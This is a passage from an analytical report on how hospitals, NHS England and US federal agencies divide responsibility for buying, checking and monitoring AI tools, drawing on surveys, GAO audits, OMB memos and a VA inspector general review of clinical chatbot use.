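Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable group, and 13% named all five. Several reviewers can catch more errors than one if each has a defined job. Banks, for example, have frontline staff, risk managers and internal auditors check their models in turn. The survey doesn't show whether hospitals divide the work this way, and in a hospital that names all five groups, each may expect another to do the checking.

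Small hospitals use less predictive AI and check it less, but size matters less than whether a hospital belongs to a larger system. In this table, the last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and count those that checked all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
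| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

A small hospital in a large system can rely on analysts at headquarters, but an independent hospital has to find its own. The share of independent hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy fell from 44% to 41% in a year when the national share rose. Independent hospitals use less AI, which limits the harm, but most of those that use it don't report checking most of their models.

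The Healthcare Financial Management Association surveyed finance chiefs at 233 health systems in the second quarter of 2025, and only 18% said their system had a mature approach to AI strategy and governance. Three-quarters of the systems in that 18% had more than $1 billion a year in patient revenue. Of all the systems surveyed, 70% had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024. More than a third of the systems that had invested in AI had no formal data policy for it, and over 80% said they lacked the resources to choose and install AI tools.

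Surveys like these can't show whether the checks worked, and neither one shows what a hospital did when a check went badly. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean a year-long comparison with patients' outcomes or a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. The finance chiefs decided for themselves what counted as mature, and information officers reporting on their hospital's technology are partly assessing their own work. About half of US hospitals did not answer the 2024 technology survey. The analysts adjusted for size, ownership and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for the possibility that hospitals with nothing to report were less likely to reply.

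A much smaller survey suggests that some of the checks may be weak. Of 25 health system executives, 23 said they evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but only 11 had a data platform or similar environment to test them in, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. At least 12 were therefore evaluating tools some other way, such as through limited pilots. Some executives said that tools embedded in a vendor's platform were hard to validate at all.

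### How committees and departments divide the work

Ganesh and colleagues studied what happens behind answers like these. Between March 2024 and March 2025 they interviewed 22 people, half in the US and half in the UK, most of them radiologists, radiation specialists or researchers in radiology departments. Radiology is a good field to study because hospitals have used AI there longer than almost anywhere else.

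Their interviewees came from 15 institutions, where practice differed widely. Some hospitals required a tool to be approved by a central committee, sometimes over several rounds. Others had a committee that commented on proposals and asked for better paperwork but rarely turned anything down. A member of one such committee worried that if it refused too forcefully, people would find ways around it. A committee that staff avoid loses track of the tools as well as control over them. Some hospitals had no AI policy in force. An American medical physicist, whose hospital was still writing one, called AI "the Wild West in medicine".

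Committees mostly did their work before a tool launched. Afterward, monitoring it often fell to the department using it, or to the doctor who had wanted to buy it, who was supposed to report back. That doctor knows the tool well but is the person least likely to want bad news about it. A British radiation oncologist described monitoring as an afterthought because the initial approvals had taken so much effort. The oncologist also pointed out that a hospital would audit and appraise a staff member who did the same work as an AI tool. An American radiologist realized that their practice had five AI tools and wasn't really tracking quality for any of them.

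Interviewees disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Some said the department, and others wanted the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health system, or an independent body to do it. One British scientist saw little point in designing a monitoring system until "someone agrees whose responsibility it is". An American radiologist outside the big teaching hospitals said an independent body would be better, but relied on vendors to report their own performance for lack of resources.

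The interviewees mostly agreed that the clinician using the tool bears final responsibility for the patient. They cited legal liability, their duty to patients and vendors' refusal to accept liability. Ganesh and colleagues warn that this leaves doctors in what Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone", where a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. A radiologist can fairly answer for misreading a scan, but it is harder to see why they should answer for the declining performance of a model that someone else chose and nobody is monitoring, unless they had reason to suspect it. Under Thompson's test for excuses, too, ignorance excuses only those who had no reason to know.

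A clinician can also act on a tool that was never meant to replace the radiologist's opinion. A British radiologist had heard of a case in which software reported a brain hemorrhage but a radiologist found none. The treating physician could see the AI's result and insisted on a second opinion, in the middle of the night, from a specialist at another center. The hospital had decided, perhaps without much thought, who could see the software's output, and that decision let the AI influence the patient's care in a way it wasn't supposed to.

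In many hospitals, volunteers did this oversight, and some were medical students or trainees who would soon leave. Most of the American interviewees worked at academic medical centers, which have more expertise than the average hospital. The study included no IT staff and nobody from a poorly funded hospital, and only one researcher coded all the interviews. The results probably reflect the disputes inside well-equipped hospitals fairly well, and conditions elsewhere may well be worse.

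### England's AI Diagnostic Fund

US hospitals buy AI with their own money, while England has tried paying for it centrally. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service there, launched a £21 million fund for AI to help read chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, the organizations that run its general hospitals. That is an average of about £320,000 per trust.

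The fund split the work among three levels. NHS England provided the money and approved the suppliers that could compete, each network chose one tool for all its trusts, and the trusts installed and ran it. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports how this went, as part of an evaluation led by University College London. The researchers interviewed 51 people in 10 of the networks, observed 57 meetings and other events, and read 166 documents.

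The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some named a lead trust to sign, and the others agreed in a memorandum to adopt its contract, while in other networks every trust signed its own. These arrangements added several weeks. Unsuccessful suppliers also challenged decisions, sometimes through legal action, and some of the panel members choosing the tools were not confident they could tell one AI bid from another. The networks in the study chose two of the 16 suppliers that had bid.

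NHS England had expected contracts to be signed by November 2023. The three networks that the researchers followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, between four and ten months late. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools with patients, and by June 2025, 43 were. Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reported that a third of the trusts still weren't using them 18 months after contracting should have finished.

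Much of the delay came from repeated work. Trusts had different imaging systems, so suppliers often had to connect the same tool again at each one. Each trust also had its own approval process for data protection and patient safety, and many would not accept another trust's forms. Some of this repetition was surely wasteful, but a trust that copied another's safety review would learn little about how the tool works with its own scanners and staff, which is where a tool that passed elsewhere is most likely to fail.

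The fund gave NHS England a way to notice problems. Before releasing money, it required data on how services were performing without AI, and it asked for updates every six months after launch. Seven of the ten networks had trouble supplying the data quickly, partly because it was held in separate, unlinked systems. The requirement was also strongest before payment, since a trust that has been paid has less to lose by reporting late.

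The way radiologists used the tools offered a better chance of spotting a decline. Staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's, which protects their judgment from the software's influence. The suppliers' training also covered how to record whether they agreed with the AI, and a sudden rise in disagreements would show that something had changed. Ramsay and colleagues finished their study before most sites had used the tools daily, so they couldn't say whether anyone was collecting these records to monitor the tools. They did find that senior clinicians had asked who would be accountable if a condition went undetected, and that the training did not address this.

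Two of the 12 networks did not take part in the study, one of them because it was already struggling with the rollout, so the findings may understate the difficulties. They also don't show whether patients benefited. A separate randomized trial, the largest of its kind, tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. It covered 93,326 X-rays at five English trusts, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists reported some scans faster, so a hospital that monitored only the software would have recorded a success. But UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, announced in March that patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. The trial changed nothing else in the patients' care, so the time saved at the first step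 could easily be lost while they waited for the next one.

NHS England has kept the model. Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding* describes a further investment under the same fund, which now also covers heart tests and digital therapies.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and its critics

American hospitals have no equivalent of NHS England, but most answer to the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit and the main US hospital accreditor. On September 17, 2025, the Joint Commission published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies (CHAI, 2025).

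Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers seven areas, including privacy, staff training and the reporting of safety problems. On split authority, it sensibly recommends that a hospital designate someone with technical expertise to lead its use of AI and keep its board informed about how the tools are doing. It also recommends that the hospital name who monitors each tool, check tools that influence treatment more often than those that do paperwork, and set up a channel for the vendor to report updates and the hospital to report faults. The guidance is weakest on the link between buying a tool and running it. It advises only that the vendor and the hospital discuss during contracting which of them will do the monitoring, so a hospital could follow that advice and still sign a contract that leaves the question open.

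Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many hospitals can afford to comply. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals are more likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, figures close to the stricter 2023 results from the national survey. They also question why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. A hospital hiring a doctor relies on a state license instead of testing the doctor's competence itself, but no agency licenses AI this way.

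The comparison with a licensing agency is good up to a point. A central body could establish once whether a model works at all, which would have spared many hospitals the early Epic sepsis model. But it couldn't establish whether the model still works in a particular ward two years later, so hospitals would need some local checking even with a perfect agency, though much less of it.

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI tools before hospitals bought them, and the Biden administration promoted the idea. The plan collapsed in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said that members cared more about monitoring AI tools after launch. One of the country's best-funded hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee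 a handful of models. If that is typical, following the guidance would require small hospitals to do work that a rich one can barely afford.

Critics of the coalition, including a large venture capital firm, said that a group with members like Google and Microsoft would write rules that favored established companies over startups. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that in October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, called the coalition a potential "cartel" and said "They don't speak for us." Anderson replied that its work was voluntary. The objection about industry influence is reasonable, but the administration did not offer a public alternative for testing the tools.

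The guidance is also not a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, it mattered mainly because a court hearing a malpractice case might take it as evidence of reasonable care. The Joint Commission added an incentive in June 2026 by launching a voluntary certification for organizations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification covers governance, data, bias, monitoring and training, but not individual tools. CHAI published accompanying playbooks, including one on managing outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the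 certificate, in *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026). Voluntary certificates tend to attract organizations that were already doing the required work, and independent hospitals with unchecked models have the least reason to apply.

Radiology is moving toward closer inspection of AI. Jeffries (2026) reported on December 2, in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, that the American College of Radiology will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. Because the program covers only radiology, its inspectors could ask for records of disagreements between radiologists and software, which a general hospital survey would never reach.

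Hospitals can also learn from one another's failures. The 2025 guidance encourages them to report AI safety problems confidentially to an independent body, and in August 2026 the patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reports from many hospitals could show that the same update had caused trouble in ten of them, which no single hospital could see. But somebody has to recognize an error and decide to report it, which is more likely when software writes the wrong drug into a chart than when a sepsis score misses a few more patients each month.

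## Which federal office answers for AI that one office buys and another uses?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the rules for both buying and using AI in federal departments, while American hospitals have no single authority that does both. OMB issued two memos on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 makes the office that uses a tool answerable for its risks. M-25-22 requires the officials who sign the contract to get the vendor to agree to whatever the using office will need later, such as access for testing. This works only if those officials foresee the needs and have the time and freedom to write them into the contract. Both memos were still on the White House list of OMB memoranda in July 2026, with no replacement.

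### What the using office must do

OMB gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who could be an existing official such as the chief information officer. The officer promotes AI across the agency and also oversees compliance with the rules on its risks, two duties that can conflict. The officer also keeps an inventory of the agency's AI uses, which the agency must publish and update at least once a year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to produce an inventory.

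The strictest rules apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and tracking private vehicles over time in public places. A use can still be high-impact if a human checks the output. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule them.

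Before an agency uses a high-impact AI tool, it must test the tool and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the tool must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people harmed by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these steps, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements.

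OMB wants a trained official at "the lowest appropriate level" to sign, preferably someone accountable for the result the tool is supposed to achieve. This is close to Thompson's remedy of making named people responsible, and it gives the decision to someone who knows the work. It also has the weakness that Ganesh and colleagues found in hospitals, where the doctor who had wanted a tool also reported on it. The independent reviewer is meant to correct for that but only comments, so the official can sign anyway.

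Agencies can use AI without some or all of the safeguards in three cases. First, the chief AI officer, and no one else, can waive one or more safeguards for a particular tool if following them would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, recertify the waiver each year and publish a summary. Second, a pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, but OMB sets no maximum length or number of users. Third, neither memo covers AI that forms part of a national security system.

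Other central offices can also influence which uses get the safeguards. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This reading is defensible because the test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and a résumé summary written for a manager may not be. But if the software ranks 800 applications and the manager reads only the top 30, the software has in practice rejected the other 770. An agency that relied on OPM's advice without checking how its managers used such a tool could classify it wrongly.

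### What the purchasing office must do

The purchase memo's requirements begin earlier, before the agency has chosen a product. OMB requires the agency to assemble a team with expertise in areas such as law, privacy, security and civil rights, identify the tool's foreseeable uses, and make an initial judgment on whether any is likely to be high-impact. If so, the agency must tell bidders, when practicable, and tell them which documents they will have to supply. It should also test the competing products as far as it can.

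The contract must then bind the vendor to the safeguards in the use memo and let the agency evaluate the tool regularly, for example every three or six months. The agency must choose the data for its own tests. OMB adds that the vendor should not have access to this data, which should be as close as possible to what the tool will process in practice. These are good terms, since a hospital with the same rights could have rerun Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model every six months.

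OMB names a responsible official for some of these steps and leaves others to "the agency":

| Step | Who OMB makes responsible |
|---|---|
| Judge before purchase whether uses are likely to be high-impact | The agency, with help from a team of officials |
| Put testing and monitoring rights in the contract | The agency |
| Approve the system's security before launch | "An appropriate agency official" |
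| Review the impact assessment | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool |
| Accept the risk | The official who signs the assessment |
| Waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer, personally |
| Keep the inventory and track high-impact uses | The chief AI officer |
| Set up the process for monitoring tools in use | The chief AI officer |
| Carry out the monitoring | The agency |

No single official has to follow a tool from the contract to daily use. Departments can appoint one, and those that take the memos seriously probably will, but a department can meet every requirement in the table without anyone having read both the contract and the impact assessment. OMB also doesn't give the chief AI officer a vote on purchases. Agencies must let "relevant agency officials" review planned purchases and offer feedback, but the purchasing office may be free to ignore that feedback.

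### Where the two memos don't meet

The largest mismatch is in timing. The use memo covers AI that agencies already have, while the purchase memo covers only contracts from competitions opened after September 30, 2025, and older contracts renewed or extended after that date. An agency that signed a five-year contract in 2024 for software that flags suspicious benefit claims had to meet the safeguards by April 2026, but it may have no right to test the software until the contract comes up for renewal. OMB partly anticipated this and lets an agency that can't inspect a model test it from outside, by sending it queries and studying the answers. That would catch many errors, but a contract that restricts testing might rule it out.

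The two memos also define high-impact AI a little differently. In the use memo, the AI's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision, while in a footnote to the purchase memo, it must be "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. A contracting officer who worked from the footnote could therefore conclude that a risk score used alongside an interview was not high-impact, and leave out contract terms the using office would need. But the footnote refers to the use memo's definition, so that definition presumably governs, and the difference may just be careless drafting.

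Software with built-in AI is harder to deal with. The purchase memo exempts common commercial products that merely include AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, unless people buy them mainly for the AI. It also exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. These exemptions let agencies renew office software without convening a team of lawyers. But the use memo applies to any function that relies on AI. If staff started relying on the word processor's assistant to decide appeals, the agency would have to apply all the safeguards, even though the product's contract might contain none of the terms that support them.

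Vendors can also add AI after the sale. OMB asks agencies only to "consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, so this protection is optional even when the buyer has no other way of finding out. A free model that staff download raises a similar problem, because nobody buys it. Under OMB's later memo on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies need not apply the new purchase rules to models with a free open-source license, but they should set up a procedure to check them before use.

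That memo, issued in December 2025, carries out a presidential order on ideological neutrality in AI. Some of its requirements would help the using office, whatever one thinks of the order. Vendors must supply documents on a model's training, risks and test scores, along with user guides and a way for users to send feedback, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Pentagon sent its own guidance on the neutrality rules to its purchasing leaders in October 2026, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

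### How much the overseers can see

The 94 requirements that GAO counted in 2025 came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. One of the ten oversight and advisory groups, the White House's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, deals mainly with research priorities, so it is unlikely to notice a bad contract term at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). OMB is best placed to notice one because it writes the memos and receives the inventories, but it declined to meet with GAO for the study.

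Earlier attempts to make agencies keep good records have been slow to work. In December 2023, GAO reported that agencies' inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that some entries were incomplete or wrong. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. By July 2025, 16 of those agencies had carried out none of their recommendations, and the other three had carried out four in total. Federal agencies reported that their use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

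### Thirteen purchases up close

The best evidence on how federal agencies buy AI in practice is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who supported each purchase. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the results can't show how common any problem is. All 44 contracts also predate OMB's two memos, so the report identifies problems the memos had to solve but can't show whether the memos solved them.

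GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a customer service chatbot. GSA officials told the auditors that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, without their asking for one. A maintenance chatbot is unlikely to hurt anyone, but GSA is the government's central purchasing agency, and if it acquires AI without setting requirements, smaller offices surely do too. According to GAO, agencies get new features sooner when vendors take the lead. But a contract without AI terms leaves the agency more exposed to unexpected bills and to "model drift", the gradual loss of reliability that can also affect hospital tools.

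The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, had trouble with a generative AI tool it had requested to help communities draft hazard mitigation plans. These plans set out how a town will reduce damage from floods, fires and other disasters. Officials could not meet their deadlines if they competed a new contract, so they ordered through an existing one on a GSA schedule, a catalog of approved vendors and prices. Because this limited the AI terms they could add, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after purchase to improve its planning features. Under the three-step test, FEMA's staff could have learned of a problem and were the right people to act on it, but they had no usable power to do so. Homeland Security had retired the tool by February 2026.

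A second FEMA tool scanned aerial images for buildings damaged in disasters. Officials noticed that it had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of doing so. FEMA then extended the contract for another year, and GAO warned that other FEMA staff who used the same contract might not learn of the problem. FEMA also couldn't share the tool's results with state and other federal agencies, because it hadn't secured the rights to them when it signed the contract. Homeland Security has since retired this tool as well.

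VA lost a different kind of knowledge, the lessons from a purchase it abandoned. It had paid for software that read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, so that staff could alert crisis responders. In January 2023 it dropped the software before putting it into regular use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Nobody wrote down what they had learned, although VA had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention.

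None of the four agencies GAO reviewed systematically collected lessons from their experience with AI tools, because none of their policies required it. When one office buys a tool and another uses it, the next purchasing office needs to know about the user's experience to write a better contract. OMB had told agencies to share what they learned through an online library run by GSA, but agencies that keep no records have little to put in it. GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

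GAO checked the policies in force in September 2025, but agencies had until December 29 to bring theirs into line with OMB's purchase memo, so some may have fixed the problem shortly after the audit. The shortage of experts will take longer to fix. Officials at every agency in the study said they struggled to get data scientists and engineers, and VA staff working on a tool for benefit claims said this made it hard even to decide how to compare bids. OMB's plan for a team of officials from many fields depends on agencies having such people to spare.

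Maven, a Pentagon system that analyzes images to find potential military targets for people to assess, began without clear written requirements because the department wanted it quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries that the contracts didn't specify. They now add performance measures before signing follow-on contracts, and they give several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to a large one. Officials could make these changes because they kept buying for the program, whereas an office that makes a single purchase has no follow-on contract in which to correct the first.

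### When GSA buys for everyone

The government is moving more of its buying to GSA. In 2025, OMB directed agencies to consolidate their purchases there, and in August GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that made their models available across the government. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can use several companies' models. Central buying has advantages, since GSA can hire experts that a small agency can't afford, and one negotiation replaces dozens.

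GSA's role adds a third party to the split between buyer and user. GSA negotiates the price and general terms, another agency places the order, and an office inside that agency uses the model. Under OMB's use memo, the agency using the model must still assess it, accept the risk and monitor it, even though it may have had little say in the terms. FEMA was in this position with its planning tool.

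GSA officials told GAO that they run performance tests on the leading models on USAi to see how results change over time and whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. They also said that high-impact uses need additional testing. GSA can tell an agency that a model has become worse at summarizing documents in general, but only the agency can find out whether it summarizes disability claims fairly. The purchase memo's first step, identifying foreseeable uses, is also nearly impossible for a general chatbot, because one employee may use it to tidy an email while a VA clinician may consult it about a patient.

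Low prices have made this division looser. Until October 31, 2026, agencies could buy Anthropic's Claude models for $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Access for 10,000 employees would cost $10,000, too little to give anyone a reason to ask what the employees were doing with it. Charges based on use are now replacing these deals. OpenAI's new agreement with GSA, which runs through 2028, bills by consumption (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*), and agencies have had to pay for the previously free USAi since September (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). An agency's budget office can at least see from a rising bill that use has risen, though not what anyone used the model for.

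GSA has also strengthened its contract terms with a standard AI clause, adopted in the fall of 2026 after two rounds of public comment and effective October 19 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause closes two of the gaps in OMB's purchase memo. It expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain AI, and it requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, makes its outputs more biased or degrades its performance. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

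Under the clause, a vendor's warning helps a program office only if the official who receives it knows which offices use the model. In a government-wide agreement, that official may work in a different agency from all of them. The vendor also has to notice the change and judge it material, and a model could get worse at one agency's task without getting worse on the vendor's own tests. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to, so the older contracts, which have the weakest terms, may not get it.

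### When the central buyer stops offering a product

An office that relies on a centrally bought model can lose it through a decision made elsewhere or because an agreement expires. Three of GSA's AI deals were due to expire at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's successor agreement was announced on September 10. Anthropic's existing deal got a one-month extension through a website update, reported on September 17. On October 27, four days before the extension ended, GSA announced a new agreement with Anthropic that has no minimum purchase and a 40% discount on charges for the amount of text the models process (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026)).

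Offices did not necessarily lose access to Claude in those weeks. But an office that had built its work around the $1 price and had no advance notice had less than a week, at a time it hadn't chosen, between learning the new terms and starting to pay under them. The new arrangement could be more expensive for an office with a few heavy users and cheaper for one with many occasional users.

A sudden withdrawal would be harder to handle than a price change. If GSA suspended a model over a safety problem, it could protect every agency at once, using a quick, limited remedy that city councils usually lack. But the offices using the model would have to replace it. OMB requires an agency to reassess high-impact AI after a significant modification, which includes changes to a tool's underlying structure that make earlier evaluations misleading. Switching to another company's model would almost certainly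 qualify, so the using office would have to work without AI until it had tested the new model and updated its impact assessment.

USAi offers several vendors' models, which makes switching technically easier, and the purchase memo requires contract terms that make it less expensive, such as rights to move data. If the government ends a contract because the contractor was at fault, GSA's clause makes the contractor share the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, a removal that cost $150,000 would leave the agency paying at least $50,000. An agency that expects to pay that much may hesitate to end a contract even when it has good cause.

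### One agency's tool in another agency's hands

Federal agencies also use tools that belong to someone else. In 2021 GAO asked agencies that employ law enforcement officers how they used face recognition. Fourteen used systems owned by non-federal bodies, such as states and private companies, in criminal investigations, and 13 of the 14 did not know which of these systems their staff were using. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used no outside systems, then polled its staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. GAO recommended that the 13 agencies track this use and assess its risks.

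OMB's memo on AI use now addresses some of the same issues. It presumes that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact, so the chief AI officer must track it. But searches run through another agency leave no contract for the officer to find, so the officer depends on staff to report them, as Milwaukee's police commission did.

US border and immigration agencies share a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Both agencies belong to Homeland Security, so they answer to the same secretary and come under the same chief AI officer. OMB addresses its rules to whole departments and lets them decide which component should do the assessment. When two agencies share an app, each could reasonably think the other had assessed it. Hospitals run the same risk when they name five groups to check one model.

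OMB's definition of a significant modification includes a significant change in the "context, scope, or intended purpose" of a tool. Comparing a traveler's face with a passport photo at an airport is a different task from identifying a stranger on a street far from the border. On the street, the lighting is worse, the person did not expect an identity check, and the software may have to search a large database instead of comparing one photo. An assessment of the first use would be little help in predicting errors in the second. The agency that borrows the tool should therefore do its own assessment, and one of its officials should sign it.

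The right to a human review is harder for two agencies to share. Someone an officer misidentified on the street would have to know that the officer had used an app and which agency could correct the record. If the officer's agency controlled the decision and the other agency controlled the photo database, an appeal to either one could fix only part of the mistake.

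## What happened when the Department of Veterans Affairs gave clinicians general chat tools?

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) both buys AI tools and runs them in the country's largest medical system. Yet it gave its clinicians two general-purpose chatbots without testing them for clinical work, and nobody there was responsible for tracking the chatbots' mistakes.

The VA Office of Inspector General began a national review in October 2025. The inspectors were worried enough to publish a warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on January 15, before they had finished. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11. The inspectors read policies and internal messages, interviewed leaders, and looked at how staff shared tips on using the chatbots. They found a risk to patients but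 did not measure harm, because they did not search patients' charts for AI errors.

### Four offices

Four offices, one of them in a different department, had some part in keeping the chatbots safe. The chief AI officer's team works in VA's technology office. The National AI Institute, which had three staff, belongs to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals and clinics. In 2025 these two teams steered VA's health care AI together through what the inspectors called "an informal collaboration". Hospitals and program offices could also build or buy AI without formal approval, though they might consult either team.

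The National Center for Patient Safety, also in VHA, helps run the programs that catch and study medical errors. It learns of errors through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, where staff record them along with near misses. VHA shares that system with the Defense Department's Defense Health Agency.

The under secretary for health is in charge of the AI institute and the safety center, but not of the chief AI officer's team or the Defense Health Agency.

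### Two ways to draft the same note

VA built one of the chatbots, VA GPT, itself. The other, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, is available to all VA staff. VA lets staff use both with patient information. A doctor can paste in the transcript of a visit, type an instruction (a "prompt") asking for a clinical note, and copy the result into the patient's record.

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact, so federal safeguards applied: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training, extra human oversight, a way to appeal, and consultation with users and the public.

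VA gave neither chatbot the label, so none of these safeguards was mandatory for either. But staff were using the chatbots for much the same work. Two VHA employees had built an app, hosted on the chief AI officer's discussion site, where colleagues could share prompts. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and judged 79 to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes.

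People who share prompts are probably keener on AI than most, so these numbers can't show how much of the chatbots' use is clinical. VA had no way to measure that. The discussion site had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but that figure doesn't show how many clinicians used the chatbots to draft notes. Clinical use was not hidden, since staff were sharing prompts for it on a site that the chief AI officer's team ran.

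The tools probably got different labels because they arrived for different purposes. In its October 2025 AI strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) planned to "rapidly expand" cheap general-purpose tools but to pilot the scribe and expand it only if the pilot succeeded. According to MeriTalk, VA's inventory of AI uses describes VA GPT as a help with administrative tasks and says VA has set up more than 95,000 users. That description presumably fit many of them, but some were using VA GPT to write medical records, and OMB defines high-impact AI by what people use it for.

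According to the strategy, VA GPT cost $1.25 per user per month, or roughly $1.4 million a year for 95,000 users. That price was as unlikely to attract scrutiny as the price of GSA's $1 chatbots.

VA's labels were also inconsistent. According to Air Force Times, it classed the chatbot on its public website as high-impact, but not the chatbots that were drafting veterans' medical notes. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA's 2025 inventory has a category for uses that are presumed to be high-impact but that VA decided were not, and that VA left this category empty. VA listed 215 uses as high-impact and 152 as not. It seems never to have treated the chatbots' clinical use as an exception it had to justify.

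Charles Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, told Congress that every AI system needed the same security approval as any other software before it received veterans' data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. Like the IT reviews in many cities, this approval can establish that a chatbot won't leak a patient's record, but not that it will summarize the record correctly.

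### The search engine comparison

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using the chatbots was like using a search engine, and that the user was responsible. A doctor who looks up a drug interaction online is responsible for acting on the result, and nobody expects the hospital to write an impact assessment for the search engine.

The inspectors called the search engine analogy flawed. A search engine links to existing pages, whereas a chatbot combines and rewrites material into something new, such as an entry in a patient's chart. A doctor can open a link and judge the source. Checking a drafted note is harder because the doctor has to remember the visit or go back to the transcript, and a note can read well even when a symptom is missing.

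During the review, neither chatbot could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. VHA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat. This should help with questions about current treatments, but it does little to make a note about a particular visit more accurate.

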